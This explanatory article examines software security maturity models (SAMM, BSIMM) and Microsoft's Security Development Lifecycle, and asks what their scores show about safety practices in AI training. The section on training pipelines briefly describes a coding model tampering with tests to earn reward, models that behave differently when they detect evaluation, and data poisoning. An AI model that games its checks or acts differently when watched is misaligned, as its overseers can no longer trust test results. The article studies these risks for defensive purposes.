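# What software security maturity models show about safety practices in AI training

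## What is a secure development maturity model, and what is a training pipeline?

A maturity model is a list of practices, usually arranged in levels, for rating how developed an organisation's way of working is. In software security, the practices include reviewing code for flaws and tracking third-party components. An assessor notes which practices the organisation follows and turns the answers into a score. The organisation can then compare its score with last year's or with those of its peers. Software companies have used such models for security since 2009.

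A training pipeline is the series of steps that turns raw data into a working AI model. Several groups now score companies that make large AI models on their safety work, much as maturity models score software companies on their security work. Whether this method suits AI training depends on what the scores have shown in software and on how closely training a model resembles writing a program.

### Practices, levels and scores

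The Software Assurance Maturity Model, or SAMM, is a good example because the full model is public. OWASP, a volunteer community that publishes free security guidance, maintains it. SAMM divides software development into five business functions (governance, design, implementation, verification and operations), each with three practices. Every practice has two streams, or lines of related work, and each stream has one activity at each of three maturity levels, for 90 activities in all.

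One stream concerns dependencies, the outside components on which a program relies. At level 1, OWASP asks whether the team has solid knowledge of its dependencies. A "yes" requires, among other things, a current inventory for every application and a quick way to find which applications a newly published vulnerability affects. Level 2 requires a formal process, with a list of approved components and automatic alerts. At level 3, the build system does not build software that contains a vulnerable component unless someone has explicitly accepted the risk or shown that the alarm is false. Such a check is a gate, a point in development that work may not pass until it meets stated conditions.

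A "no" is worth 0, a "yes" for some applications 0.25, for at least half of them 0.5, and for most or all of them 1. A stream's score is the sum of its three answers, from 0 to 3. A practice's score is the average of its two streams, and further averaging gives the overall score. OWASP's *SAMM Scoring* gives the example of a team that builds web applications. The team has written down its build process for some applications (0.25) and knows the dependencies of nearly all of them (1). It scores 0 on the practice's other questions, so its practice score is the average of 0.25 and 1, or 0.625 out of 3.

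That looks dismal, but OWASP does not expect everyone to reach 3. Each organisation sets a target for each activity according to its own risks, then works out how close it has come:

percent to target = 1 − (sum of the gaps ÷ sum of the targets)

The web team's targets add up to 3.5 and its gaps to 2.25, so it is 36% of the way to its targets. If a team exceeds a target, the gap counts as zero, so the surplus cannot make up for a shortfall elsewhere. A plain average can hide a shortfall. OWASP points out in its guidance on comparing organisations that practices scoring 0, 3 and 3 average a respectable 2, even if the practice that scored 0 is critical. OWASP also advises a bank to compare itself with banks of similar size in its region, because a score means little without suitable peers.

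### Where the models came from

The idea of a maturity model began in industrial quality control. Philip Crosby's 1979 book *Quality is Free* described five stages in how a company's management of quality develops. Ron Radice and his colleagues at IBM, working under Watts Humphrey, adapted the scheme to software. In 1986 Humphrey took it to the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University sponsored by the US Department of Defense, because the government wanted a way to judge its software contractors. Humphrey (1987), in *Characterizing the Software Process*, described five levels running from "initial", where work is improvised, to "optimized", where an organisation uses data about its process to improve it. By his test, a group that drops its procedures in a crisis and simply codes and tests is probably at the lowest level, whatever its manuals contain.

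The institute developed the scheme into the Capability Maturity Model (CMM). *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1* (Paulk, Curtis and colleagues, 1993) describes the model's levels as an ordinal scale, meaning that they have an order but no fixed distances between them. Level 4 ranks above level 2, but is not necessarily twice as good.

The CMM dealt with cost, schedule and quality in general. Two models applied the idea to security in 2009. Pravir Chandra wrote the first version of SAMM, according to OWASP's *The Model*. SAMM is a prescriptive model, which sets out what organisations should do, and a team can fill in the questionnaire by itself. The Building Security In Maturity Model, or BSIMM, drew on interviews at nine companies, as RCPmag's *First Data-Based Security Maturity Model Released* reported at the launch. It is a descriptive model that records what organisations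 do, and outside assessors carry out the interviews. In *BSIMM*, McGraw, one of the model's three original authors, calls it a reflection of software security and warns against reading it as a how-to guide. Black Duck (2026), the security company that now runs the survey, published the 16th edition in February.

The distinction between descriptive and prescriptive models is less clear in practice. Paulk and colleagues called the CMM descriptive and "normative" but not prescriptive, because it did not tell an organisation how to reach the next level. According to Black Duck's *What is the BSIMM?*, the company offers customers a separate plan that turns their BSIMM results into instructions. A manager who sees that most rivals follow a practice will probably feel some pressure to follow it too, whatever the model was intended to do.

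The distinction still affects what we can conclude from a score. A practice gets onto a descriptive list because assessors have seen companies do it, and onto a prescriptive list because experienced people recommend it. Both are decent reasons, but neither requires anyone to have checked that the practice reduces the number of security failures.

### The four stages of a training pipeline

Training a current AI model means adjusting a vast set of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs come close to what its developers want. A programmer writes the instructions that a computer follows, but nobody writes down a trained model's behaviour in advance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, divides development into six stages. The last three (building the model into a product, putting it into use, and monitoring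 it there) can be grouped as release, which leaves four stages.

The first stage is **data curation**, in which developers decide which sources to use, in what proportions, and what to filter out. They typically give extra weight to sources such as Wikipedia and books, and remove duplicates so that the model does not memorise repeated text, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). They may also remove private information or dangerous knowledge. For Olmo 3, an open model with published data and methods, the developers drew a mix of about 6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from a cleaned pool of 9 trillion, according to *Olmo 3* (2025). No one can read that much text, which makes it vulnerable to data poisoning, in which someone plants material so that the model learns a behaviour its developer did not intend. The usual safeguard against tampering is provenance, a verifiable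 record of where something came from and how it was made, but text collected from across the internet often lacks such a record.

**Pretraining** is the long, expensive run in which the model learns general knowledge and skills from this material. Developers decide how large the model will be, how much computing power to use and when to stop. A run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The Olmo 3 team used up to 5.9 trillion tokens for the main run, followed it with two much shorter runs on specialised data, and assembled a set of tests to guide its choices. During pretraining, the model can absorb something unwanted from ordinary text, even though nobody planted it there. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) examines the possibility that writing about AI in the training data causes "self-fulfilling" misalignment, in which a model comes to behave like the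 badly behaved AIs it has read about.

**Fine-tuning** turns the general model into a useful one. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, they give each output a score, the reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The reward may come from human judgements or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. Fine-tuning uses far less data than pretraining. The Olmo 3 recipe that *Alignment Pretraining* follows has 2.1 million examples, plus 150,000 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. The choice of what to reward is important because the reward only approximates what the developer wants. If a coding model is rewarded whenever the tests pass, it can earn the same reward by tampering with the tests as by writing good code, and training may teach it to tamper.

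**Release** is the decision to let people use the model. The developer chooses whether to publish the weights for anyone to download or keep them on its own servers, and decides which safeguards to add. Many developers of the most capable models have a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. The evidence for the decision comes mostly from tests, which can mislead. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the report's press release as carried by the Australian news agency AAP, states that some models can tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. A clean result from such a model may reveal little about how it behaves outside tests.

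In practice the stages overlap, and different companies sometimes carry them out. A firm that fine-tunes another organisation's pretrained model may have excellent practices and still know almost nothing about the data it was trained on. Maturity models rate one organisation at a time, so they are an awkward fit for training pipelines.

### Security and safety

Security is protection against an attacker. Safety means that a model does not cause harm, whether or not there is an attacker. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, illustrate the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the message and sent with it, lets the receiver detect errors caused by noise. It does not protect against someone who alters the message on purpose, because that person can compute a new checksum. Detecting tampering requires a code that depends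 on a secret key.

A system can be safe but not secure, or the reverse. A self-driving car may drive safely in normal conditions but be open to hackers, and a medical system may protect its records well while its built-in biases harm patients. Safety and security also affect each other, as when someone hijacks the car and crashes it.

People in the field use "safety" inconsistently. Lin and colleagues would limit it to unintended harm and use "security" for deliberate attacks. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) collects some definitions close to theirs, but also Wikipedia's, which includes misuse. The International AI Safety Report also uses the word broadly. In the broad sense, which fits the definition given above, security measures protect against only some of the harms that safety covers.

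A security checklist handles data poisoning fairly well, because there is an intruder to keep out and data to protect. A badly chosen reward involves no intruder, so the model can learn to cheat even if every access control works and every reviewer signs off. In OWASP's *Navigating the AI Frontier* (2026), the maintainers of SAMM judge that SAMM's existing practices remain necessary for AI systems, but that it covers risks such as data poisoning only at a high level and gives developers "a starting point".

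### Practices, outcomes and confounders

Suppose a town wants to know whether winter tyres prevent crashes. It can count how many drivers fit them, which is a practice measure, a record of what people do. It can also count crashes, which is an outcome measure, a record of what happened as a result. If the town is in the mountains and has more winter tyres and more crashes than a town on the coast, the tyres are probably not to blame, because icy roads lead people both to buy winter tyres and to crash. Ice is a confounder, a third factor that affects both the practice and the outcome and so creates a false link between them. A confounder can also make a practice look more effective than it is. Within a single town, the people who buy winter tyres may be more cautious drivers, who would have crashed less whichever tyres they used.

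SAMM and BSIMM scores measure security practices, while the number of vulnerabilities found after release measures an outcome. Company size is the obvious confounder when comparing them. A large company can afford a software security group, the internal team that runs its security programme, so it will tend to score well. It also has more code in which outsiders can find flaws, so it may report more vulnerabilities than a small firm that does no security work.

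Humphrey, one of the field's founders, warned in 1987 against using process data to compare projects, because the difficulty of the work could vary by more than five to one between types of product. He added that the data would get worse once managers used it to judge people. Paulk and colleagues made a related distinction between a process's capability, the range of results one expects from it, and its performance, the results it actually delivers. A maturity level is a claim about capability, and only a record of performance can test it.

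For security, that test would compare organisations of similar size that make similar products, to see whether those that follow more of the listed practices go on to have fewer failures. If they do, would the same hold for training an AI model, where the failure may be a behaviour that neither an attacker nor a developer intended?

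## What does BSIMM measure, and what has it found?

Answering that would take records of both practices and failures from the same companies. BSIMM records the practices but does not count the vulnerabilities that the companies go on to ship. By 2023 its assessors had examined 273 companies and noted which security activities each one carried out, according to Black Duck's *BSIMM14 Report* (2023). Weir, Migues and colleagues, in *Infiltrating Security into Development*, knew of no other study of secure development on a similar scale.

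### How an assessment works

BSIMM surveys only companies that already have a software security group, though the group can be small. Weir and colleagues report that among the 211 companies that took part up to April 2020, the median security group had six people and the median number of developers was 800. The smallest tenth of the groups had one person each.

The assessors then hold about 20 interviews, in person where possible. They speak to the head of the security group, some of its members, people who must carry out security measures, and people whose work those measures affect. Interviewing people in different roles is a safeguard, because the head of the group may sincerely describe a policy that half the developers have never heard of. The whole assessment takes about a month of one consultant's time.

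The assessors decide whether the company earns credit for each activity on the list. Black Duck asks whether enough of the organisation does the activity, whether people do it in a repeatable way, and whether they do it thoroughly enough to manage the risk. Weir, Migues and Williams report in *Exploring the Shift in Security Responsibility* that assessors also calibrate their decisions against those that other assessors have made elsewhere. BSIMM gives no partial credit, so an assessor who finds code review in 40% of a company's teams has to decide whether 40% is enough. SAMM, by contrast, awards a quarter or half a mark for partial coverage.

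The company's score is the number of activities it earned credit for, out of 128 in recent editions. Each activity adds one point, whether it is giving someone the job of promoting software security inside the company or hiring outside testers to attack its products.

A participating company receives a scorecard that shows its own results and how many participants do each activity, with a comparison to similar firms. Black Duck illustrates this with an invented company credited with 41 activities. This company does the most common activity in nine of the model's 12 practices (groups of related activities, such as training or code review). It has no security checkpoints, although 118 of the 130 real participants do. Black Duck advises companies to work out whether the missing activities would be necessary or useful, and sees no inherent reason to adopt every activity.

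### What the levels mean

BSIMM, like SAMM, has levels 1 to 3, but its levels are based on how common an activity is. SAMM's are based on experienced people's judgment that each step is more advanced than the one before. For BSIMM, Black Duck counts how often it sees each activity and puts the most common ones at level 1, less frequent ones at level 2 and rare ones at level 3. It adds that the rarer activities are often harder to carry out.

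BSIMM sets an activity's level by how common it is compared with other activities in the same practice. In BSIMM14, 38 companies documented how their software complies with regulations, which is a level 3 activity in the compliance practice. Only 15 had an internal forum for discussing attacks, but that is a level 2 activity because most activities in the attack practice are rare. Eight of its 11 activities were each carried out by 20 companies or fewer. A level 3 activity in one practice is therefore not necessarily rarer or harder than a level 2 activity in another.

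Activities can also change level as they become more or less common. For BSIMM14, Black Duck moved five activities to a level for more common activities and two to a level for rarer ones. One of the five, identifying the open-source components in a company's software, went from level 2 to level 1 because more companies had taken it up. Weir and colleagues found it in 41% of assessments between 2015 and 2020, and by 2023 it appeared in 101 of 130 companies, or 78%. New activities always start at level 3 with zero observations, since nobody yet knows how common they are.

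Level 3 activities are generally uncommon, but a company can do them without doing the lower-level ones. Black Duck's invented company, for example, has credit for hiring outside specialists to do deep-dive penetration testing, in which testers attack a system to find ways in. This is a level 3 activity that 30 of the 130 real companies do. The invented company has no credit for ordinary outside penetration testing, a level 1 activity that 114 of the real companies do.

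### What most companies do

The fullest recent picture comes from BSIMM15, whose scorecard appears in Black Duck's *Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM)*, a brochure for the service. It covers 121 companies and 128 activities. The most common are:

- having an incident response team or working with one (111 companies)
- putting security checkpoints into the development process (109), though far fewer companies enforce them
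- using automated code review tools (106)
- identifying privacy obligations (105)
- hiring outside penetration testers (104)

Other activities were rare. Three companies protected the integrity of their development tools, three scanned automatically for malicious code, and one included software supply chain risks in its risk management. Two activities had no observations because they were new to the model.

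Scores most often fell between 31 and 40, roughly a quarter to a third of the list. The counts on the scorecard add up to 5,710, an average of 47 per company, so a minority of high scorers must pull the average up. The high scorers tend to have older programmes and to have gone through several assessments. This might be because companies improve with practice and measurement, or because companies with weak programmes do not come back. In the previous edition, Black Duck found that programmes up to 18 months old typically carry out about 33 activities, which is already within the most common range.

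### How to read a rise of 22%

Each BSIMM edition reports growth figures that are easy to misread. Suppose 20 of 121 companies carry out an activity one year and 22 of 111 do so the next. The number of companies has risen by 10%. The share of companies has risen from 16.5% to 19.8%, which is an increase of 3.3 percentage points, or about 20% relative to the first year. All three figures are correct, but a press office is likely to prefer the last because it is the largest.

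Black Duck (2025) announced that the number of organisations producing software bills of materials had risen by 22%. A software bill of materials is a list of the components in a program. The BSIMM14 and BSIMM15 scorecards show 22 companies of 130 and then 25 of 121, so the number had risen by 14%. The 22% is the relative rise in the share. The same check works for the other headline figures in that release:

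| Activity | BSIMM14 | BSIMM15 | Rise in number | Rise in share, in percentage points | Relative rise in share | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software bills of materials | 22 of 130 | 25 of 121 | 14% | 3.7 | 22% | 22% |
| Scanning code repositories for third-party components | 2 of 130 | 3 of 121 | 50% | 0.9 | 61% | 67% |
| A research group that develops new attacks | 20 of 130 | 24 of 121 | 20% | 4.5 | 29% | 30% |
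| Adversarial tests ("abuse cases") | 3 of 130 | 6 of 121 | 100% | 2.7 | 115% | "doubled" |

The 67% increase reflects a rise from two companies to three. The share of companies rose by 61%, or by 67% if the shares are rounded to 1.5% and 2.5% before dividing. DEVOPSdigest's *Real-World AppSec Priorities Observed in BSIMM15* repeated the 67% figure as evidence of what companies now prioritise. Earlier editions also reported large percentage increases based on small numbers of companies. The *BSIMM Foundations Report* (2022) from Synopsys, which ran the survey before Black Duck, reported 175% growth in efforts to find and fix every instance of a defect discovered in live software. A year later, the survey credited 14 of 130 companies with this practice.

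The average participant's score rose by less than one activity between BSIMM14 and BSIMM15, in a year when the headlines reported rises of 22%, 30% and 67%. The BSIMM14 scorecard has 6,037 marks for 130 companies, an average of 46.4, and the BSIMM15 average is 47.2.

### AI in BSIMM16

BSIMM16, the 2026 edition, covers 111 organisations with about 223,700 developers in total. Black Duck announced that, for the first time in the survey's history, AI had reshaped security priorities more than any other force. It cited a 10% rise in the use of attack intelligence to track new AI vulnerabilities, a 12% rise in the use of risk ranking to decide where AI-written code is safe to deploy, and a 10% rise in the use of custom rules in code review tools to catch flaws typical of AI-written code.

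These findings concern code that programmers write with AI tools and attacks on software that exploit or use AI, not the training of AI models. Black Duck's commentary on the edition warns that code from a language model can look clean and professional while leaving out important security controls. That is a problem for anyone who ships software, but it arises after someone else has trained the model. None of the 126 activities in BSIMM14 covers how a developer chose its training data, what a reinforcement learning run rewarded, or how a finished model behaves. If an AI company went through an assessment, its score would describe the software around its models.

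Even for AI-written code, the evidence is weaker than the announcement suggests. The first figure is based on an activity called "gather and use attack intelligence", for which the scorecard records only a yes or no. A company that tracks AI vulnerabilities gets the same mark as one that has tracked ordinary vulnerabilities for ten years, so the link to AI must come from what assessors heard in the interviews or from Black Duck's interpretation of the trend.

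The press release gives no counts, so it is also unclear whether these percentages are relative rises in the share of companies or rises in percentage points. If the 10% for attack intelligence is a relative rise, the number went from 77 of 121 companies to 78 of 111, which is one more company. If it means ten percentage points, the number rose to about 82. The 12% for risk ranking fits no whole number of companies as a relative rise from 55 of 121, but it fits a rise of 12 percentage points to 64 of 111. The AI figures may therefore use a different measure from the one in the 2025 release. The announced 29% rise in companies that offer security advice through open collaboration channels fits a relative rise in share, from 38 of 121 to 45 of 111. The number of those companies rose 18%.

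The model has changed little in response to AI. BSIMM15 was the first edition with a section on AI and machine learning, and it added an activity to "create standards controlling and guiding the adoption of new technologies", in Black Duck's words. Black Duck also pointed to five existing activities that could help with AI security, including mandatory code review. BSIMM16 then left the framework unchanged for the first time in its history, which Black Duck takes as a sign that application security has matured. This seems at odds with the claim that AI is transforming the field. Elsewhere, Black Duck offers a partial explanation, saying that leading companies are adding AI to their existing reviews and policies instead of treating it separately. Another possible explanation is that BSIMM is slow to add new practices because it lists what many companies already do.

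### What developers adopt first

Each annual BSIMM report mostly describes a single point in time. Weir, a researcher at Lancaster University, and his colleagues used the anonymised records behind those reports, which cover 322 assessments of 211 companies between 2008 and April 2020. One co-author, Sammy Migues, helped create BSIMM.

Weir and colleagues took the 43 activities that development teams, rather than the security group, carry out and sorted them by purpose. Sixteen prevent vulnerabilities, 20 detect them before release, and seven respond to those found in a product already in use. When two authors sorted the activities independently, their agreement was only 0.51 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. It reached 0.89 after they settled some definitions, such as counting a review that finds a design flaw as detection rather than prevention.

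Twelve of the 43 were much more common than the rest. Each appeared in more than half of the assessments since 2015, and 92% of assessments included at least six of them. Six of the twelve, such as outside penetration testing and automated code review, detect flaws. Four, such as tracking a bug found in live software until someone fixes it, respond to flaws. Only two prevent flaws: securing the computers and networks on which the software runs, and turning legal and regulatory constraints into software requirements.

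An assessment records what a company is doing at the time, but not when it started. To find out which activities come first, Weir and colleagues compared consecutive assessments of the 70 companies that had more than one, and calculated how much of each kind of activity was new. Suppose a company went from four detection activities to five and from two preventive activities to four, keeping all the old ones. A fifth of its detection activities and half of its preventive activities are new, so prevention came later.

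On average, the new share was nine percentage points higher for prevention than for detection. The difference is statistically solid but small, and it varied a lot between companies. The gap between the twelve common activities and all the others was 29 points, so companies do tend to start with the twelve. The researchers also expected companies to adopt response before detection, but found no sign of this. They set their hypotheses in advance and tested their analysis on scrambled data before running it on the real records, which makes these results more trustworthy than those of most surveys of this kind.

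Weir and colleagues conclude that the twelve activities are probably the most cost-effective for a company to adopt. This is the weakest step in the paper, and their own explanation of the adoption order undermines it. A company that responds to a known vulnerability can show its managers what the money bought, but one that prevents vulnerabilities has nothing to show. The paper also cites research suggesting that prevention is the better investment. If companies adopt what they can justify in a budget meeting, the popular activities are the ones with visible results, which may not be the ones that work best.

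Companies also dropped activities between assessments. Mandatory code review was among the five they most often took up and also among the five they most often gave up. The average company's use of the activities drifted downwards until about 2015. By 2020, the use of preventive activities had roughly doubled from its 2015 level, and detection had grown by about 30%. Weir and colleagues suspect that the early decline reflects the mix of companies that joined in those years, and they call the later growth indicative, not statistically proven.

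### Scores and headcount

In the companion article, Weir and colleagues looked at the 73 activities that the security group carries out. They call eleven of these a starter pack, and each of the eleven is in use at 61% or more of the companies. Six concern governance, such as writing a security policy and identifying privacy obligations. Weir and colleagues recommend the starter pack as first steps, again because so many leading companies use it.

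They then asked what predicts how many of the 73 activities a company carries out. Industry hardly mattered. The best predictor was the number of security specialists, counted as the security group plus its "satellite", the developers and testers elsewhere in the company who act as security champions. Across 190 assessments since 2015, the correlation between the share of activities in use and the logarithm of this headcount was r = 0.69. On a logarithmic scale, an increase from 10 specialists to 100 is associated with about the same increase in activities as one from 100 to 1,000.

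The article mistakenly states that headcount explains 69% of the variation between companies. The correlation is 0.69, and the share of variation that a straight line explains is the square of that, about 48%. By the same calculation, the size of the security group alone explains about 31%, and the number of developers about 24%.

Even at 48%, this is a strong relationship for data on companies, and it means that a high score partly reflects how many security people a company employs. More staff may be able to do more things, or companies that care about security may both hire more people and do more. Company size could also confound the relationship, although the weaker correlation with the number of developers suggests that size doesn't fully explain it.

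Companies with security champions score higher partly because BSIMM counts the champions programme itself. Creating a satellite (a group of champions), training its members and looking out for new ones each earn a point. Black Duck reports that companies with champions scored 25% higher on average in BSIMM14, and describes this as the measurable impact of the decision to have them. In the previous edition, the gap was 35%, or about 13 activities. Two or three of those activities could be the champions programme itself, and the comparison cannot show how much of the rest the champions caused.

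### Who takes part, and who publishes

The companies in BSIMM volunteer and pay to take part, and they are not typical of companies in general. Of the participants up to 2020, 79% were based in the Americas, 17% in the EU or the UK, and 4% in the Asia-Pacific region. Weir and colleagues sampled 107 companies that allowed BSIMM to name them and found 55 on the Forbes list of the world's 2,000 largest public companies. They expect their results to hold for other medium to large companies with a security group, but see no justification for extending them further. The survey therefore has little bearing on a start-up of 30 people.

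Outsiders cannot check the figures either. The records are confidential, and even an anonymised copy might identify companies, because BSIMM publishes the names of many participants. The 2021 paper states that nobody can independently verify its calculations, and its authors all had to sign non-disclosure agreements.

The sample also changes between editions, which makes trends hard to trust even after the percentages are sorted out. BSIMM13 and BSIMM14 both cover 130 companies, but 23 left in between and 23 others joined. The participants' combined number of developers fell by about a third, from about 409,000 to about 268,000. Black Duck measured only 32 companies in the year before BSIMM14. If those included all 23 newcomers, just nine existing participants had a fresh assessment, and the scores for the other 98 were carried over from earlier assessments. Most of the change between the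 two editions would then come from the turnover in participants, with very little from companies changing their practices.

All of the companies in the first BSIMM provided security awareness training, but there were only nine, and BSIMM's creators had picked them because they were known for highly effective programmes. In BSIMM15, 62 of 121 paying customers provided it. DEVOPSdigest describes the decline as striking, but the original 100% is almost no evidence about the industry as a whole. Training may really have declined, and the fall from 58% to 51% between BSIMM14 and BSIMM15 is a fairer comparison.

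Black Duck, the publisher, also has a commercial interest in the results. Its *The standard for AppSec maturity* is a sales page for assessments, and the company sells security products too. This gives it a reason to headline whatever is growing fastest and to present a higher score as progress. That doesn't make the counts wrong, and because Black Duck prints the full scorecards, readers can catch problems with figures like the 67%.

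BSIMM's largest gap is that it does not measure outcomes. Its database records facts about each company, such as its industry and number of developers, and the activities that the assessors found there. It does not record breaches, vulnerabilities found after release, or how long a company takes to fix them. Weir and colleagues note that BSIMM assumes that companies fix vulnerabilities and deal with security incidents, and does not count either as an activity. Black Duck nevertheless markets BSIMM as a "what works" report made up of "proven activities". The interviews do establish that large companies carry out these activities, and often keep paying for them year after year. But a company's BSIMM score would not change if its products became easier to break into while its security programme stayed the same.

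## Did Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle reduce vulnerabilities?

Unlike BSIMM, Microsoft has published both a detailed account of its security practices and counts of the flaws that people later found in its products. Since 2004 it has required most of its product teams to follow the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), a set of steps that runs from a product's first plans to the years after its release. In Threatpost's *Microsoft Cites Progress in SDL Report, Advocates More Adoption of ASLR, DEP*, McGraw said that Microsoft had invented some of BSIMM's rare level 3 activities. If strong security programmes reduce vulnerabilities, the reduction should appear in Microsoft's products.

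### How the SDL works

The SDL grew out of Microsoft's response to worms such as Code Red and Nimda, which spread through its software in 2001. In January 2002 Bill Gates emailed his staff to make security a priority, and several teams then stopped their normal work for a "security push", in which they took training, reviewed old code and changed risky default settings. *The Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner, 2010) describes the pushes as a fairly quick way to make improvements, but immature and ad hoc. Microsoft launched the SDL in July 2004 to spread the same work across all of development.

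The rule applied to software that handles personal data, runs in organisations or connects to a network. Naraine (2005) reported in *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* that this covered about 90% of the products Microsoft shipped. Stand-alone games for very young children were among the exceptions.

*The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes the process phase by phase. In the requirements phase, a central security team assigns each product an adviser, who tells the product team which security conditions it must meet before release. Later versions of the process added "bug bars", minimum standards for each stage and for the project as a whole.

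**Design** centres on threat modelling. For each component, the team lists what an attacker might want, the interfaces an attacker could use to reach it, and how likely each attack is, then chooses a countermeasure for each threat. The team also tries to shrink the attack surface, the part of a program that outsiders can reach. Microsoft's 2012 guidance told teams to leave a feature off by default if fewer than 80% of users needed it.

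During **implementation**, programmers follow coding standards that ban some error-prone functions. They also run static analysis tools, which scan code for known kinds of mistakes, and fuzzing tools, which feed a program malformed input to see whether it breaks. Other developers read the code for flaws that the tools miss. **Verification** begins when the product is complete enough for outside users to try. The team then holds a security push, which covers both new code and old code carried over from earlier versions.

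Before **release**, the product faces a final security review. The central security team runs it, two to six months before the software is finished, so that the people who built the product do not judge it alone. Howard, in *How Do They Do It?*, lists the main steps:

- The product team answers a questionnaire, for example on which network protocols it has fuzzed.
- Reviewers re-examine bugs that the team decided not to fix, in case some are security flaws with the wrong label.
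- They check whether flaws found in earlier versions, or in competitors' products, also affect this one.
- Testers try to break into the high-risk components.

The reviewers then write up their findings, and Microsoft decides whether to release the product or rework parts of it. Lipner and Howard insist that the review is more than a pass-or-fail test and cannot find every remaining flaw. If it finds many flaws, they think Microsoft should ask which earlier phase went wrong, since fixing only those bugs would leave the cause in place.

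The last phase is response. Staff investigate each flaw that outsiders report, ask which test or tool could have caught it, and use the answers to revise the SDL. Microsoft made these revisions every six months at first and yearly from late 2007.

### The counts

The best-known claim for the SDL comes from Microsoft (2005), where Michael Howard said that Windows Server 2003 had 63% fewer critical or important vulnerabilities in its first year than Windows 2000. Naraine gives the underlying counts as 62 and 24, a fall of 61%.

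Other counts of the same two products differ considerably. A year earlier, Microsoft had reported 40 serious security bulletins (public notices of fixes) for Windows 2000 Server and nine for Windows Server 2003 over the first 320 days of each. Joe Wilcox, an analyst at Jupiter Research, counted 28 and 15, as Rossi (2004) reported in *Windows Server 2003 security questioned*. The New York Times figures quoted in *Counting Vulnerabilities* (2005) are 69 and 41 over two and a half years.

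The table sets these beside the other product pairs for which Microsoft gave numbers. The percentages are calculated from the counts.

| Older and newer version | Unit | Period | Older | Newer | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003 | Serious bulletins (Microsoft) | First 320 days | 40 | 9 | 78% |
| Same | Bulletins (Wilcox) | First 320 days; about 11 months for the newer version | 28 | 15 | 46% |
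| Same | Serious bulletins or vulnerabilities (Microsoft) | First year | 62 | 24 | 61% |
| Same | Bulletins (Microsoft) | Two and a half years | 69 | 41 | 41% |
| SQL Server 2000, before and after Service Pack 3 | Bulletins | 15 months each | 13 | 3 | 77% |
| Exchange 2000, before and after Service Pack 3 | Bulletins | 21 months each | 7 | 1 | 86% |
| Office XP and Office 2003 | Bulletins | First 594 days | 11 | 6 | 45% |
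| Windows XP Service Packs 1 and 2 | Bulletins | Year to June 2005 | 35 | 18 | 49% |
| Windows XP and Windows Vista | Vulnerabilities, fixed and unfixed | First year | 122 | 66 | 46% |

Vulnerabilities fell in every pair of versions compared, which is some evidence that the lifecycle helped. The size of the fall is much less certain, with estimates for a single pair of Windows versions ranging from 41% to 78% depending on who counts, what they count and for how long.

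The first-year figures of 62 and 24 are probably counts of individual vulnerabilities, although Lipner and Howard label them as bulletins. One bulletin can cover several vulnerabilities, and Howard's 63% refers to vulnerabilities. Windows 2000 had 69 bulletins in total after two and a half years. If 62 serious ones had come in the first year, at most seven of any kind could have followed in the next 18 months, which is hard to believe.

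The sources for the Vista row also disagree, but by less. Wilson's *Windows Vista Security One Year Later* gives 68 fixed flaws for Windows XP, while Microsoft's *Vista Vulnerability report published for Year 1* gives 65. Computerworld reported a total of 129 instead of 122. All three describe the same study by Jeff Jones, a Microsoft security strategist. The fall is between 45% and 49% whichever total is right.

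The time window also affects the result. Over the first 320 days, Windows Server 2003 had nine bulletins and Windows 2000 had 40. Subtracting those from the two-and-a-half-year totals leaves 32 for Windows Server 2003 and 29 for Windows 2000. The subtraction is rough because the longer count may include less serious bulletins, but it suggests that the newer system's advantage came mostly in its first year.

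### What else changed

Microsoft made all of these comparisons except Wilcox's recount. None has a control group of similar products developed without the Security Development Lifecycle, so other changes between the two versions could explain the fall in vulnerabilities.

The 63% figure is evidence about an intensive one-off effort backed by Microsoft's top management, and only indirectly about the routine process that followed. Windows Server 2003 went on sale in April 2003, more than a year before the SDL existed. Lipner and Howard treat it as a product of most of the SDL's steps because it had been through the 2002 security push and an early form of the final security review. But the first products to go through the full process came out in November 2005, according to Microsoft's announcement that month.

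Default settings changed as well. Lipner and Howard report that the final review had a significant effect on which features were on by default in Windows Server 2003. Reducing exposure is part of the SDL and protects customers, but it leaves any flaws in the code. In one bulletin, Microsoft rated a flaw in LSASS, the Windows component that handles logins, critical on Windows 2000 and low on Windows Server 2003. A count of critical and important flaws includes it only for Windows 2000, although both systems contain it.

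Microsoft also assigned the ratings. It had used a different scale when Windows 2000 came out, and critics suspected that this distorted the comparison. A member of Microsoft's security staff replied in *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count* (2004) that the company had re-rated the old bulletins under the new rules. That fixes the mismatch in scales, but it also means that Microsoft employees graded the older product in hindsight, knowing what the comparison was for.

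Microsoft's bulletin counts fell partly because the company began to group its fixes into monthly batches. ESJ (2005) reported that critics accused it of hiding the true number of flaws this way. In October 2005, nine bulletins covered 14 flaws. Naraine gives company-wide totals of 72 bulletins in 2002, 51 in 2003 and 45 in 2004, but these are weak evidence for the SDL because of the grouping and because most of the fall came before the SDL was mandatory.

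Vulnerability counts also depend on how widely a product is used, because researchers and criminals look for flaws where there are many users to attack. Gartner's John Pescatore told Computerworld that companies were slow to move to Vista, and one critic quoted by SC Magazine argued that malware writers had no reason to bother with a system nobody ran. Pescatore still called Vista a major improvement over XP. He thought a better measure would be what attackers target and how much trouble patching causes.

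Vulnerability counts were changing across the industry too, though sources disagree about the direction. Microsoft's own figures for late 2010 showed disclosures falling industry-wide, with the most critical ones declining since 2006, according to ESJ's *Security Vulnerabilities Down but Still Strong* (2011). If so, Microsoft's numbers could have fallen without the SDL. Secunia, a company that tracked software flaws, found instead that none of the 20 vendors with the most vulnerabilities had reduced their totals between 2006 and 2011. That group almost certainly included Microsoft, so Secunia's finding doesn't support the SDL either.

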